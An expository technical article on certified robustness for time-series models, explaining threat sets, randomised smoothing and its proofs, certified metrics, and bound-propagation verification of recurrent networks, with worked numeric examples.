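# Certified robustness for time-series models: what statistical-feature methods guarantee

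## What does it mean to certify a time-series model?

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proving that a model's output will not change when someone alters its input within stated limits. Researchers developed most of its methods for image classifiers. Time-series models, which read measurements taken over time, are open to the same kind of tampering and are already used in heart monitors, industrial sensors and particle accelerators.

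A time series is a set of measurements in time order. For example, a chest strap that records heartbeat and movement produces several streams of numbers, each gaining one value per time step. A recording with n streams, or channels, and T time steps is an n × T table of numbers, written X. A classifier F assigns each table one label from a fixed list. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022), which introduced the TSA-STAT framework, gives the example of a monitor for patients with cardiac arrhythmia that predicts the likelihood of cardiac failure from wearable devices.

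An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong output, although the true label has not changed. For example, a heart monitor might give a different answer even though the patient's heart is behaving as before. A mathematical definition can't check the true label, so papers usually assume it is unchanged if the altered input is close to the original. Belkhouja and Doppa define an adversarial example as an altered series within a distance ε of the original series X to which the model F gives a different label. Large models pretrained on many kinds of series are also vulnerable. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) found that minimal changes to the input could reverse the trend of a forecast, shift it in time or change its amplitude.

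NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it queries and read the answers.

### The statement and its parts

A certificate is a proof of the following statement about one input X:

for every X′ in S(X), F(X′) = F(X).

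S(X) is the threat set, the collection of altered inputs that the guarantee allows around X. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for classifiers of byte sequences. The formula applies to every input in S(X), so a proof covers all of them, however an attacker might find one. A million failed attacks would rule out at most a million inputs, and S(X) normally contains infinitely many. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) can therefore allow the attacker white-box access and unlimited computing power without weakening its guarantee. A certificate of this kind assumes that the model stays fixed, so it does not protect against someone who corrupts the training data.

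A complete certificate specifies the model, the threat set and the confidence with which the proof holds, and each of these is easy to get wrong.

It can be unclear what counts as the model, because a deployed system usually includes more than a neural network. At CERN, a network helps operators align the bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. It reads windows of a two-channel signal from radiation monitors, after software has rescaled each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and padded the window with zeros to a fixed length. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, point out that changing a single rescaled value generally produces a window that no real signal could have produced, since its mean is no longer 0. When they ignored this and attacked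 the network's input directly, the attack tool reported that only 9.5% of 296 test windows withstood the attack. The figure rose to 76.7% when they checked the altered windows against the real pipeline and the noise they considered plausible. These are attack results, not proofs, but a proof about the network alone would not be a proof about the whole system either. Similarly, a certificate for a smoothed classifier, a new model that returns the original model's most frequent answer under random noise, does not apply to the original model.

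The threat set is most often a ball containing all series within some l2 distance of X, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all channels and time steps. Huang and colleagues instead allow a limited number of deletions, insertions and substitutions, and Liu and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching or shifting them in time to match. Fink and colleagues combine separate noise in each sensor with a disturbance that both sensors share because they respond to the same beam. A bigger threat set makes a stronger certificate as long as every series in the set should get the same label. If the set around a normal heartbeat includes a genuine arrhythmia, the certificate proves that the model will misclassify the arrhythmia.

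Some proofs are deterministic. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) computes, layer by layer, a region that contains everything the network can output for the allowed inputs. Methods that use random noise have to estimate probabilities from samples, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) capped that risk at 0.1% per input in most of its experiments. The procedure then has at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding a false certificate for each input, and a valid certificate covers every altered input in the set, not just 99.9% of them. Someone who certifies 10,000 inputs this way should allow for about ten false certificates.

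### A linear classifier on four readings

The calculation is short for a linear classifier. Suppose a watch records heart rate once a minute for four minutes, so that n = 1 and T = 4, and a classifier labels the rate "rising" or "steady". It adds the last two readings, subtracts the first two, and outputs "rising" if the result is more than 4. In symbols, the score is w·x + b with w = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and b = −4, and the output is "rising" when the score is positive.

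For the series x = (70, 72, 76, 78), the score is 154 − 142 − 4 = 8. If an attacker adds a change δ to the series, the score changes by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in size, where ‖·‖ is the l2 length. Here ‖w‖ = √(1+1+1+1) = 2, so the attacker needs a change of length at least 8/2 = 4 to bring the score down to 0. In general, the distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which Cohen and colleagues give as the exact radius of a two-class linear classifier.

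| Series | l2 distance from x | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 72, 76, 78 (original) | 0 | 8 | rising |
| 71.5, 73.5, 74.5, 76.5 | 3 | 2 | rising |
| 72.5, 74.5, 73.5, 75.5 | 5 | −2 | steady |
| 80, 82, 86, 88 | 20 | 8 | rising |

The second and third rows shift the readings in the most damaging direction, raising the early ones and lowering the late ones by equal amounts. The answer cannot change at distance 3, which is within the radius of 4, but it does change at distance 5. The last row raises every reading by ten beats, which puts the series far outside the radius but does not change the score. A radius of 4 therefore means that no series nearer than 4 changes the answer and that some series just beyond 4 does. Most series further out may still leave the answer unchanged.

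An exact method determines whether the threat set contains an input that changes the answer. A conservative method either proves that there is none or gives no verdict, and it may give no verdict even when no such input exists. For the watch, we could argue without the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that no single reading changes by more than ‖δ‖, so the score changes by at most 4‖δ‖ and the answer is safe up to distance 8/4 = 2. This proof is valid but certifies only half of the true radius, so the series at distance 3 would get no certificate although the classifier handles it correctly.

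A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, and there is no simple formula for the distance to it. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, note that exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, so the work can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had been shown to work beyond about 100,000 activations (the values a network computes on the way to its output). Most certificates for larger models are therefore conservative, and Belkhouja and Doppa describe their own as conservative too.

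### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate at X guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every X′ in the threat set, but its definition does not involve the true label, so that answer may be wrong. For example, an arrhythmia monitor that always answers "normal" has a certificate of unlimited size at every input, even though it will never detect an arrhythmia. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use a constant classifier like this one to argue that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, which is not the same as the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

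*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness and robust correctness separately. A model is robust on a set of inputs if it gives the same answer for every input in the set, and robustly correct if that answer is also the true label. Establishing robust correctness requires a test set with known labels, which is why published figures nearly always combine certificates with labels.

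### Figures for a whole test set

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance up to which a method proves the output unchanged. It depends on the method as well as the model. For the watch, the exact formula gives 4 and the cruder argument gives 2. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines the robust radius as the true distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer, and the certified radius cannot exceed it.

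Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. The figure means little without r. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. The denominator can also differ between reports. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), which examines an anomaly classifier for time series, instead reports the share of correctly classified series for which the proof succeeds. If a model classifies 80% of series correctly and the proof succeeds for 90% of those, the certified accuracy over the whole test set is 72%.

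The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs usually counted as zero. Four inputs with radii 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 have an average of 1. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a few very large radii can make up for many failures. Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach an arbitrarily large average, given enough noise samples. In their small example, half of the inputs belong to each of two classes. The constant classifier gets half of them wrong, while a second classifier predicts the correct class with probability 0.9 under noise on every input. With 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 samples its average is slightly lower, and with 200 it is higher again, 0.913 to 0.909.

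Certified accuracy is harder to inflate this way, but it is still possible. If 95% of the recordings in a test set are normal, a monitor that always outputs "normal" has a certified accuracy of 95% at every radius. Breaking the results down by class would show that it misses every abnormal recording.

Empirical robustness is the share of inputs on which all the attacks tried have failed. Fink and colleagues measured it at CERN because the rescaling step, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the input itself, is hard for formal verification tools to handle. Their network classified 93.9% of unaltered test windows correctly. Under the noise they judged plausible, an attack from one library failed on 79.4% of windows, and the same type of attack from a second library, with the same settings, failed on 83.8%. The true share cannot be as high as 83.8%, since the first library's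 attack succeeded on more windows, and a better attack might lower the figure below 79.4%. Empirical robustness is thus an upper limit on the share of inputs where the model is robust. Certified accuracy, for the same model and threat set, is a lower limit on the share where it is both robust and correct, apart from the small chance of error in probabilistic methods.

### What sequences add

Shuffling the time steps of two series in the same way doesn't change the l2 distance between them, yet most of a time series' meaning lies in its order. If the watch starts one minute late and repeats its first value, x becomes (70, 70, 72, 76). The classifier still labels this series "rising", but it lies at distance 4.9 from x, outside the certified radius of 4, because a delay changes many readings at once. Reversing x gives (78, 76, 72, 70), which has the same mean and standard deviation as x, and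 the classifier correctly changes its label to "steady".

Time series also vary in length, but an l2 ball around X contains only series of the same length as X. It therefore excludes a recording with one dropped reading, however large the radius. Huang and colleagues counted edits instead for this reason. Pal and colleagues adapted their layer-by-layer analysis to accept inputs of different lengths.

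Many models never receive a finished series. They read a stream through a sliding window, and each measurement appears in several windows before it drops out. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, point out that certificates for separate inputs wrongly assume that changing one input in a stream leaves the other predictions unchanged. An attacker can also save most of the changes for an important moment, such as a decision to buy or sell. They instead certify the average performance of a model that adds random noise to its inputs. If the attacker changes each item by ε on average, performance falls by at most w·ψ(ε), where w is now the number of items in the window and ψ depends on the noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.1, the maximum loss is about 8 percentage points for a window of two items and about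 40 for a window of ten. The bound does not grow with the length of the stream, but it does not guarantee any single prediction.

Some models output a number instead of a label. Pal and colleagues study networks that estimate the charge of a battery or the remaining life of a turbine engine. Even a tiny change in the input can shift such an estimate, so they require that the estimate change by less than a chosen tolerance if no reading changes by more than δ. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) develops guarantees for models that output a probability distribution over future values. An anomaly detector computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues consider attackers who try either to hide a real anomaly or to set off a false alarm. Their certificate holds when the proven range of the score stays on one side of the threshold.

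## How does averaging over random noise produce a guarantee?

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without examining how it works inside. It turns the original model f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. To classify a series X, g adds random noise to many copies of X, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small deliberate change to X leaves the collection of noisy copies almost the same, so it can change only a limited share of f's answers, and the proof gives an upper bound on that share.

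The method uses only the outputs of f, so f can be a network of any size or type. Cullen and colleagues list three ways researchers have proved the guarantee: differential privacy (a theory of how much one person's record can affect a published result), Rényi divergence, and a direct analysis of the worst possible base classifier. The direct analysis gives the largest radii, but Belkhouja and Doppa built their certificate for statistical features on Rényi divergence.

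### From a vote to a radius

The noise ε is usually Gaussian. Each of the n × T readings gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the user chooses in advance. In symbols, g(X) is the class c with the largest probability P(f(X + ε) = c).

For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

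1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of X (100 in most of their experiments) and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Run f on a new and larger set of noisy copies and count how many it assigns to A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1) = 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1. The second step needs new copies because the top class in a small sample may lead partly by luck, and counting the same copies again would overstate its probability.

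Suppose σ = 0.4 and f assigns 950 of 1,000 noisy copies to A. The true probability of A could be somewhat lower than the observed 0.95. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of bounding a proportion, gives a lower bound of about 0.925, the probability at which a count of 950 or more would occur only once in 1,000 repetitions. Since Φ⁻¹(0.925) = 1.44, the certified radius is 0.4 × 1.44 = 0.58. Using 0.95 directly would have given 0.66, without accounting for the chance that the sample overstates A's probability.

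The certificate therefore covers every change with an l2 length of 0.5. An attacker could spread such a change evenly over a single channel of 128 steps, moving each step by 0.5/√128, or about 0.044. The attacker could also move four readings by 0.25 each, or one reading by the full 0.5. The base classifier has to classify inputs with much larger random noise, which typically moves each reading by about 0.4 and has a total l2 length of about 4.5.

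A longer series does not necessarily get a worse certificate. Cohen and colleagues show that an image classifier can tolerate more noise per pixel at higher resolution, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. The same argument applies when a sensor doubles its sampling rate, if each old reading is the average of two new ones. The classifier can average each pair first, so it tolerates √2 times as much noise and its certified radius grows by the same factor. A radius of 0.5 over 128 steps becomes 0.71 over 256 steps. In both cases, a change spread evenly over the series can be up to 0.044 per step.

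### Why the radius holds

Let δ be any change of length d. The noisy copies of X form a cloud around X, and those of X + δ form an identical cloud shifted by δ. Sampling has established only that f returns A on at least a fraction p of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers with this property, the proof finds the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud.

Such a classifier should give its other answers where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and answers A on the near side and something else on the far side. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

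The flat boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from X. Moving the cloud's centre towards it by d lowers the share of A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This lower bound on A's share of the votes is above 1/2 exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so σΦ⁻¹(p) is the radius. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least Φ(1.44 − 1.25) = 57.5% of the votes, regardless of which network produced the original 950 votes for A.

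With several classes and a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The simpler formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so q = 1 − p.

We can check the formula on the watch that labels a heart rate as "rising" or "steady". Its score for the original series was 8 and its true radius was 4. Noise with σ = 4 beats gives the score a standard deviation of 8, so the score stays positive in Φ(1) = 84.1% of noisy copies, and the formula gives 4 × 1 = 4. With σ = 2, the share rises to Φ(2) = 97.7%, and the formula still gives 2 × 2 = 4. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged and gives its exact radius, if the probabilities are exact.

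They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, since the flat-boundary classifier would be a counterexample. The certified radius may still be much smaller than a particular network's true radius. Suppose a base classifier takes one number and outputs "no" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "yes" everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 55% of the noisy copies of 0 fall outside the interval, so g outputs "yes" at 0. The share is even larger for any other input, so g outputs "yes" everywhere. Its true radius is therefore infinite, but the formula certifies only 0.12 at 0.

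### The proof through Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a guarantee for the same smoothed classifier by measuring how far one probability distribution is from another. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[(Q(z)/P(z))^α],

where the average E is over points z drawn from P and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when Q and P are identical, and it grows when Q puts weight on outcomes that are rare under P. A larger α gives the most extreme ratios more influence.

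The argument begins with the noisy inputs. Let P be the distribution of the noisy copies of X and Q that of the noisy copies of an altered series X′ at distance L. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, the average in the definition equals exp(α(α − 1)L²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α(Q‖P) = αL²/(2σ²).

The direction of the change drops out and only its length matters.

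The classifier then turns every noisy input into a label. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, because the function cannot create differences that its inputs lack. The divergence between the label distributions around X′ and X is therefore at most αL²/(2σ²), however complicated f is.

What remains is to find how large a divergence it takes to change the most likely label. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two largest label probabilities around X. Li and colleagues find the nearest distribution in which the leading class has lost its lead. It gives the two top classes equal shares and keeps all other classes in their old proportions. Its divergence from the original distribution is

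−log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = [(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of p₁ and p₂ that leans towards the smaller one. If the noisy inputs around X and X′ differ by less than this amount, the top label must be the same around both. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the distance gives a certified radius for each α. Since the argument works for every α, the user can take the best one:

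L = the largest value, over all α > 1, of √(−(2σ²/α) · log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M)).

In the example, p₁ = 0.925 and p₂ = 0.075. Because all the votes fall in two classes, the nearest distribution without a leader is an even split. For α = 2, its divergence from (p₁, p₂) is log(0.5²/0.925 + 0.5²/0.075) = log 3.60 = 1.28. The divergence between the noisy inputs is L²/0.16, so the radius is √(0.16 × 1.28) = 0.45. The best choice, α ≈ 1.46, raises the radius to 0.46.

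The direct analysis gave 0.58 from the same votes, so the radius from this proof is about a fifth smaller. For the watch with σ = 4, it is 3.2 instead of 4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the later bound is tighter but say theirs extends more easily to other kinds of noise. With Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, their proof allows the absolute changes to sum to at most −λ log(1 − p₁ + p₂), where λ is the scale of the noise. If the vote shares under Laplace noise with λ = 0.4 were again 0.925 and 0.075, this limit would be 0.76.

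### How many draws and how much noise

The table applies both formulas with σ = 0.4 and 99.9% confidence, counting all votes outside A as votes for one rival.

| Noisy copies | Votes for A | Lower bound p | Radius, direct analysis | Radius, Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.845 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.925 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 0.948 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.933 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
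| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.52 | 1.29 |

The last three rows show that the number of draws caps the radius even when every vote agrees. A class with a true probability of 0.993 would win 1,000 draws in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, so a unanimous vote cannot establish a higher probability with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 draws and σ = 0.4, the direct formula therefore cannot certify a radius above 0.99, even for a constant classifier, whose real radius is infinite. Using 100 times as many draws raises the cap by only about 50%. Radii from two studies are hard to compare unless both used the same σ and the same number of draws.

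Extra draws also take time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 draws.

Increasing σ raises the cap in proportion, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of their smoothed classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images often fails on noisy ones. Li and colleagues instead added a training penalty for giving different outputs on clean and noisy versions of the same image, and this considerably improved their certified accuracy.

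The best σ also varies from one input to another. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a separate model to choose the noise level for each input. The usual proof assumes a single σ, but the paper shows that it still works if the chosen σ is the same throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, the method also smooths the model that chooses σ and certifies its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 15.6% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. Running the model took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

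### The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier

These radii apply to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. In the example with the interval from −0.6 to 0.6, f outputs "no" at 0 while g outputs "yes", and the certificate covers the "yes". Similarly, a neural network's output may change after a tiny alteration to X even though the vote over noisy copies hardly changes. Certifying g and then running f alone to save time therefore provides no guarantee.

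Running f once on a noisy copy is not enough either, because the guarantee concerns the most likely answer, and finding that answer takes a vote over many copies. The algorithm of Li and colleagues allows a single draw when the user wants a classification without a radius, but a single draw can give a different answer. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 noisy copies did so before anyone had attacked the series, and near the edge of the certified radius the proof allows almost half of them to do so.

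Prediction can use fewer random draws than certification. Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with 100 draws each, which took 0.15 seconds per photograph, and abstained when the leading class was not clearly ahead. The procedure abstained on 12% of the photographs, compared with 4% for 1,000 draws and 1% for 10,000. They note that an attacker can exploit abstentions. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote close to an even split, so the procedure usually abstains even though g's true answer has not changed. A heart monitor that abstains does not raise an alarm, even though it has not given a wrong answer.

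The proof requires no assumptions about f, so f can include more than the neural network. In the CERN system, for example, f could also include the rescaling step. A smoothing certificate would then cover changes to the raw signal if the noise is added to that signal, but only changes to the rescaled values if the noise is added after rescaling.

### Outputs that are numbers

A model that outputs a number has no majority answer, so the natural replacement is the average of f(X + ε) over the noise. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses this average for models that predict where road users will move. In practice, the average is taken over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and the base model needs no retraining.

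An average is sensitive to rare extreme outputs. If 999 noisy copies produce scores near 1 and one produces a score of a million, the average is about 1,000, while the median (the 50th percentile) stays near 1. Anomaly scores often have no upper limit, so Liu and colleagues smooth their detectors with a percentile instead of an average.

Percentile smoothing follows from the result for classifiers. For any number u, "the score is at most u" is a question with a yes-or-no answer, and the flat-boundary argument limits how much an alteration can change the share of noisy copies for which the answer is yes. Let h_p(X) be the score below which a share p of the noisy scores fall. For every X′ within l2 distance r of X,

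h_a(X) ≤ h_p(X′) ≤ h_b(X), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

For the median, p = 0.5. With σ = 0.4 and r = 0.2, a = Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and b = Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The median score of any altered window therefore lies between the 31st and the 69th percentile of the original window's noisy scores. If the alarm threshold is above the 69th percentile, no alteration of this size can set off a false alarm.

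These percentiles also have to be estimated from samples. Liu and colleagues sort the noisy scores and choose one far enough up or down the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 scores and 99.9% confidence, the upper limit would be roughly the 737th smallest score instead of the 691st. They can also remove some of the noise before the detector processes the window, since the denoiser counts as part of f in the proof. A further step converts the l2 radius into one for dynamic time warping.

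Forecasts add another difficulty, because a forecaster may output a probability distribution for each future time step. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* first extended randomised smoothing to this case, for a single series. It measures the change in a forecast by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A forecaster is robust at an input X if, for every allowed change smaller than η, the forecast for each future step moves by less than ε. The definition also covers changes specific to time series. For example, when a corrupted new reading arrives and the forecast window moves forward one step, the new forecast should still agree with the old one on the steps they share.

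*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to models that forecast several related series together. It shows that an attacker can distort the forecast for one series by changing only the others, for example by moving the prices of a few stocks to distort the forecast for another stock. A defence that adds noise only to the target series would not protect against this attack. An l2 certificate with noise on every channel does, because it holds however the attacker divides the change among the channels.

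Work on certified regression from 2026 gives a simple formula for the average. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, look for the largest radius within which the smoothed output moves by less than a tolerance ε. If the outputs of f under noise have variance C, the radius is

R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)).

Suppose a model estimates a battery's charge, its estimates under noise have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the user can accept a shift of 2 points. With σ = 0.4, the radius is 0.4 × √(log 5) = 0.51. Zhang and Frank enlarge the radius by also measuring how steeply the smoothed output changes near X. If the output were completely flat there, the radius in this example would rise to 0.56. They tested their method on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, so their results do not show how large the gain would be for time series.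 The variance is also hard to bound from samples if the outputs are unbounded, because the samples may miss rare extreme values.

Zhang and Frank also criticise earlier certificates for regression, which guarantee that the smoothed model's output for an altered input stays close to the base model's output for the original input. A user who deploys the smoothed model needs to know that its own output will stay close to what it was, so Zhang and Frank centre their certificates on the smoothed model's output for the original input.

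Another option is to turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question. *TrajRS* (2026) checks whether a pedestrian's predicted path stays within a safety threshold of the true path, and certifies the answer that gets at least half of the votes under noise. A model that proposes several paths can be tested on whether its closest path is within the threshold or on whether all of its paths are. Because the true path is unknown when a live forecast is made, this certificate can only be used to assess a model on recorded data.

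### Raising the vote with fixed masks

For a fixed σ and number of draws, the radius grows only if the base classifier becomes more consistent under noise. Averaging several separately trained networks improves consistency but multiplies the training time. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) achieves a similar effect with a single network.

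During training, they add noise to each series and then apply a mask that sets a random selection of time steps to zero, usually about 10% of them. This teaches the network to classify series with gaps. For certification, they generate five masks once and use them for every input. Each noisy copy passes through the network once under each mask, and the class with the highest average score gets that copy's vote. They count the votes over 1,000 noisy copies and compute the radius with the Rényi formula. Training takes about a fifth as long as training five networks, but certifying one series still takes 5,000 runs of the network.

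Noise makes the gap between the scores of the leading class and a rival fluctuate, and averaging reduces that fluctuation. If the gap is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the leading class wins with probability Φ(μ/s). Averaging m outputs with correlation ζ multiplies the variance of the gap by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m, so averaging perfectly correlated outputs has no effect. With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original value. Ignoring sampling error, a class that used to win 92.5% of the votes would then win 96.8%, and its radius under the direct formula would grow from 0.58 to 0.74.

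The calculation assumes that the network is roughly linear near X, that the gaps are normally distributed and that the masks leave the average scores unchanged. It also needs μ to be positive, because when a class trails its rival on average, less fluctuation lowers its share of the votes. A network that tends to be wrong about a series then becomes more consistently wrong. The certificate doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, because the radius is computed from the votes actually counted.

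The theorem of Cohen and colleagues explicitly allows f to be random, and the data-processing inequality holds for random functions too. Drawing new random masks for every noisy copy would therefore also give a valid certificate, provided that the method of drawing them did not depend on the input. Dong and colleagues give a different reason for fixing the masks, arguing that the theorem requires the model to return identical results for identical inputs, but the theorem has no such requirement.

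Dong and colleagues found that the masks generally worked well with convolutional and attention-based networks, which can fill a gap from neighbouring readings. Masking usually lowered the accuracy of recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a single missing value can disturb everything a recurrent network computes afterwards.

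## How are recurrent and attention networks verified directly?

The alternative to randomised smoothing is to analyse the original network over the whole threat set at once. A verifier computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every value the network could produce for the allowed inputs. If every output in the final region has the same label, the verifier has proved that the network is robust to that threat set. Most of these methods are conservative, because the computed region is larger than the true one and may include outputs that no allowed input produces.

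### Intervals and linear bounds

The simplest region is a list of intervals, one for each number inside the network. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, and an increasing function such as tanh can be applied to each end separately. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes little compute, but its bounds can be very loose for recurrent networks, which pass a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

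Suppose a watch keeps a smoothed heart rate h and moves it halfway towards each new reading x:

new h = h + 0.5(x − h).

It starts at exactly 70 and reads 72, 76 and 78, and an attacker can change each reading by up to one beat.

| Reading | Smoothed rate | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 71 | 70.50 to 71.50 | 70.50 to 71.50 |
| 76 | 73.5 | 72.75 to 74.25 | 72.25 to 74.75 |
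| 78 | 75.75 | 74.88 to 76.63 | 73.38 to 78.13 |

At the second step, interval arithmetic bounds x − h between 75 − 71.5 = 3.5 and 77 − 70.5 = 6.5, then halves these limits and adds them to the interval for h. The upper end, 74.75, is too high because it uses h = 71.5 in one place and h = 70.5 in another, although h has only one value at a time. The third step starts from this inflated interval and widens it further. If the watch raises an alarm above 77, no allowed change can set it off, but the intervals are too wide to prove this. After ten readings they would give a range of ±57 beats, while the true range is still less than ±1.

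Linear bounds avoid the problem by tracking how each value depends on the inputs. After three steps the smoothed rate is 8.75 + 0.125x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₃, so changing each input by up to one beat can move it by at most 0.875, and this bound is exact.

The formula is exact only because this unit is linear. For a nonlinear function, the verifier finds one straight line above the graph and one below it, and uses them to trace the output back to the readings. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the input to ReLU lies between −0.04 and 0.09, the best upper line joins the two end points and is 0.028 too high at 0. If the input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, a single line matches the function exactly.

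### Why gates make the bounds loose

Much of the work on recurrent networks concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), which controls its memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of another quantity passes through. At each step an LSTM computes

c = σ(f)·c_old + σ(i)·tanh(g) and h = σ(o)·tanh(c),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantities f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the new reading and the previous h. Each product depends on two uncertain numbers at once, so its graph is a curved surface, and the verifier has to bound it with planes instead of lines.

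Even the best upper and lower planes leave a gap between them. For σ(v)·tanh(z) with v and z both between −1 and 1, the surface has height 0.557 at the corner (1, 1) and −0.205 at (−1, −1). A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so any plane above the surface has a height of at least 0.176 at the centre, where the true value is 0. By the same argument with the other two corners, any plane below the surface has a height of at most −0.176 there. The gap at the centre is therefore at least 0.35. Halving both ranges would reduce this minimum to 0.11, so the gap grows quickly with the uncertainty in v and z. It also widens the range of h, which enters all the gates at the next step.

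*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first verifier with guarantees for LSTMs. The verifier searches for each pair of planes by gradient descent, then traces the linear bounds back from the output to the input. Ko, Lyu and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, cut into slices that the network reads in sequence. The table gives average l2 limits on the change to each slice for LSTMs with 32 hidden units.

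| Slices | Certified limit | Smallest change found by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.232 | 1.33 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 0.140 | 1.07 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 0.059 | 0.91 | 15.3 |

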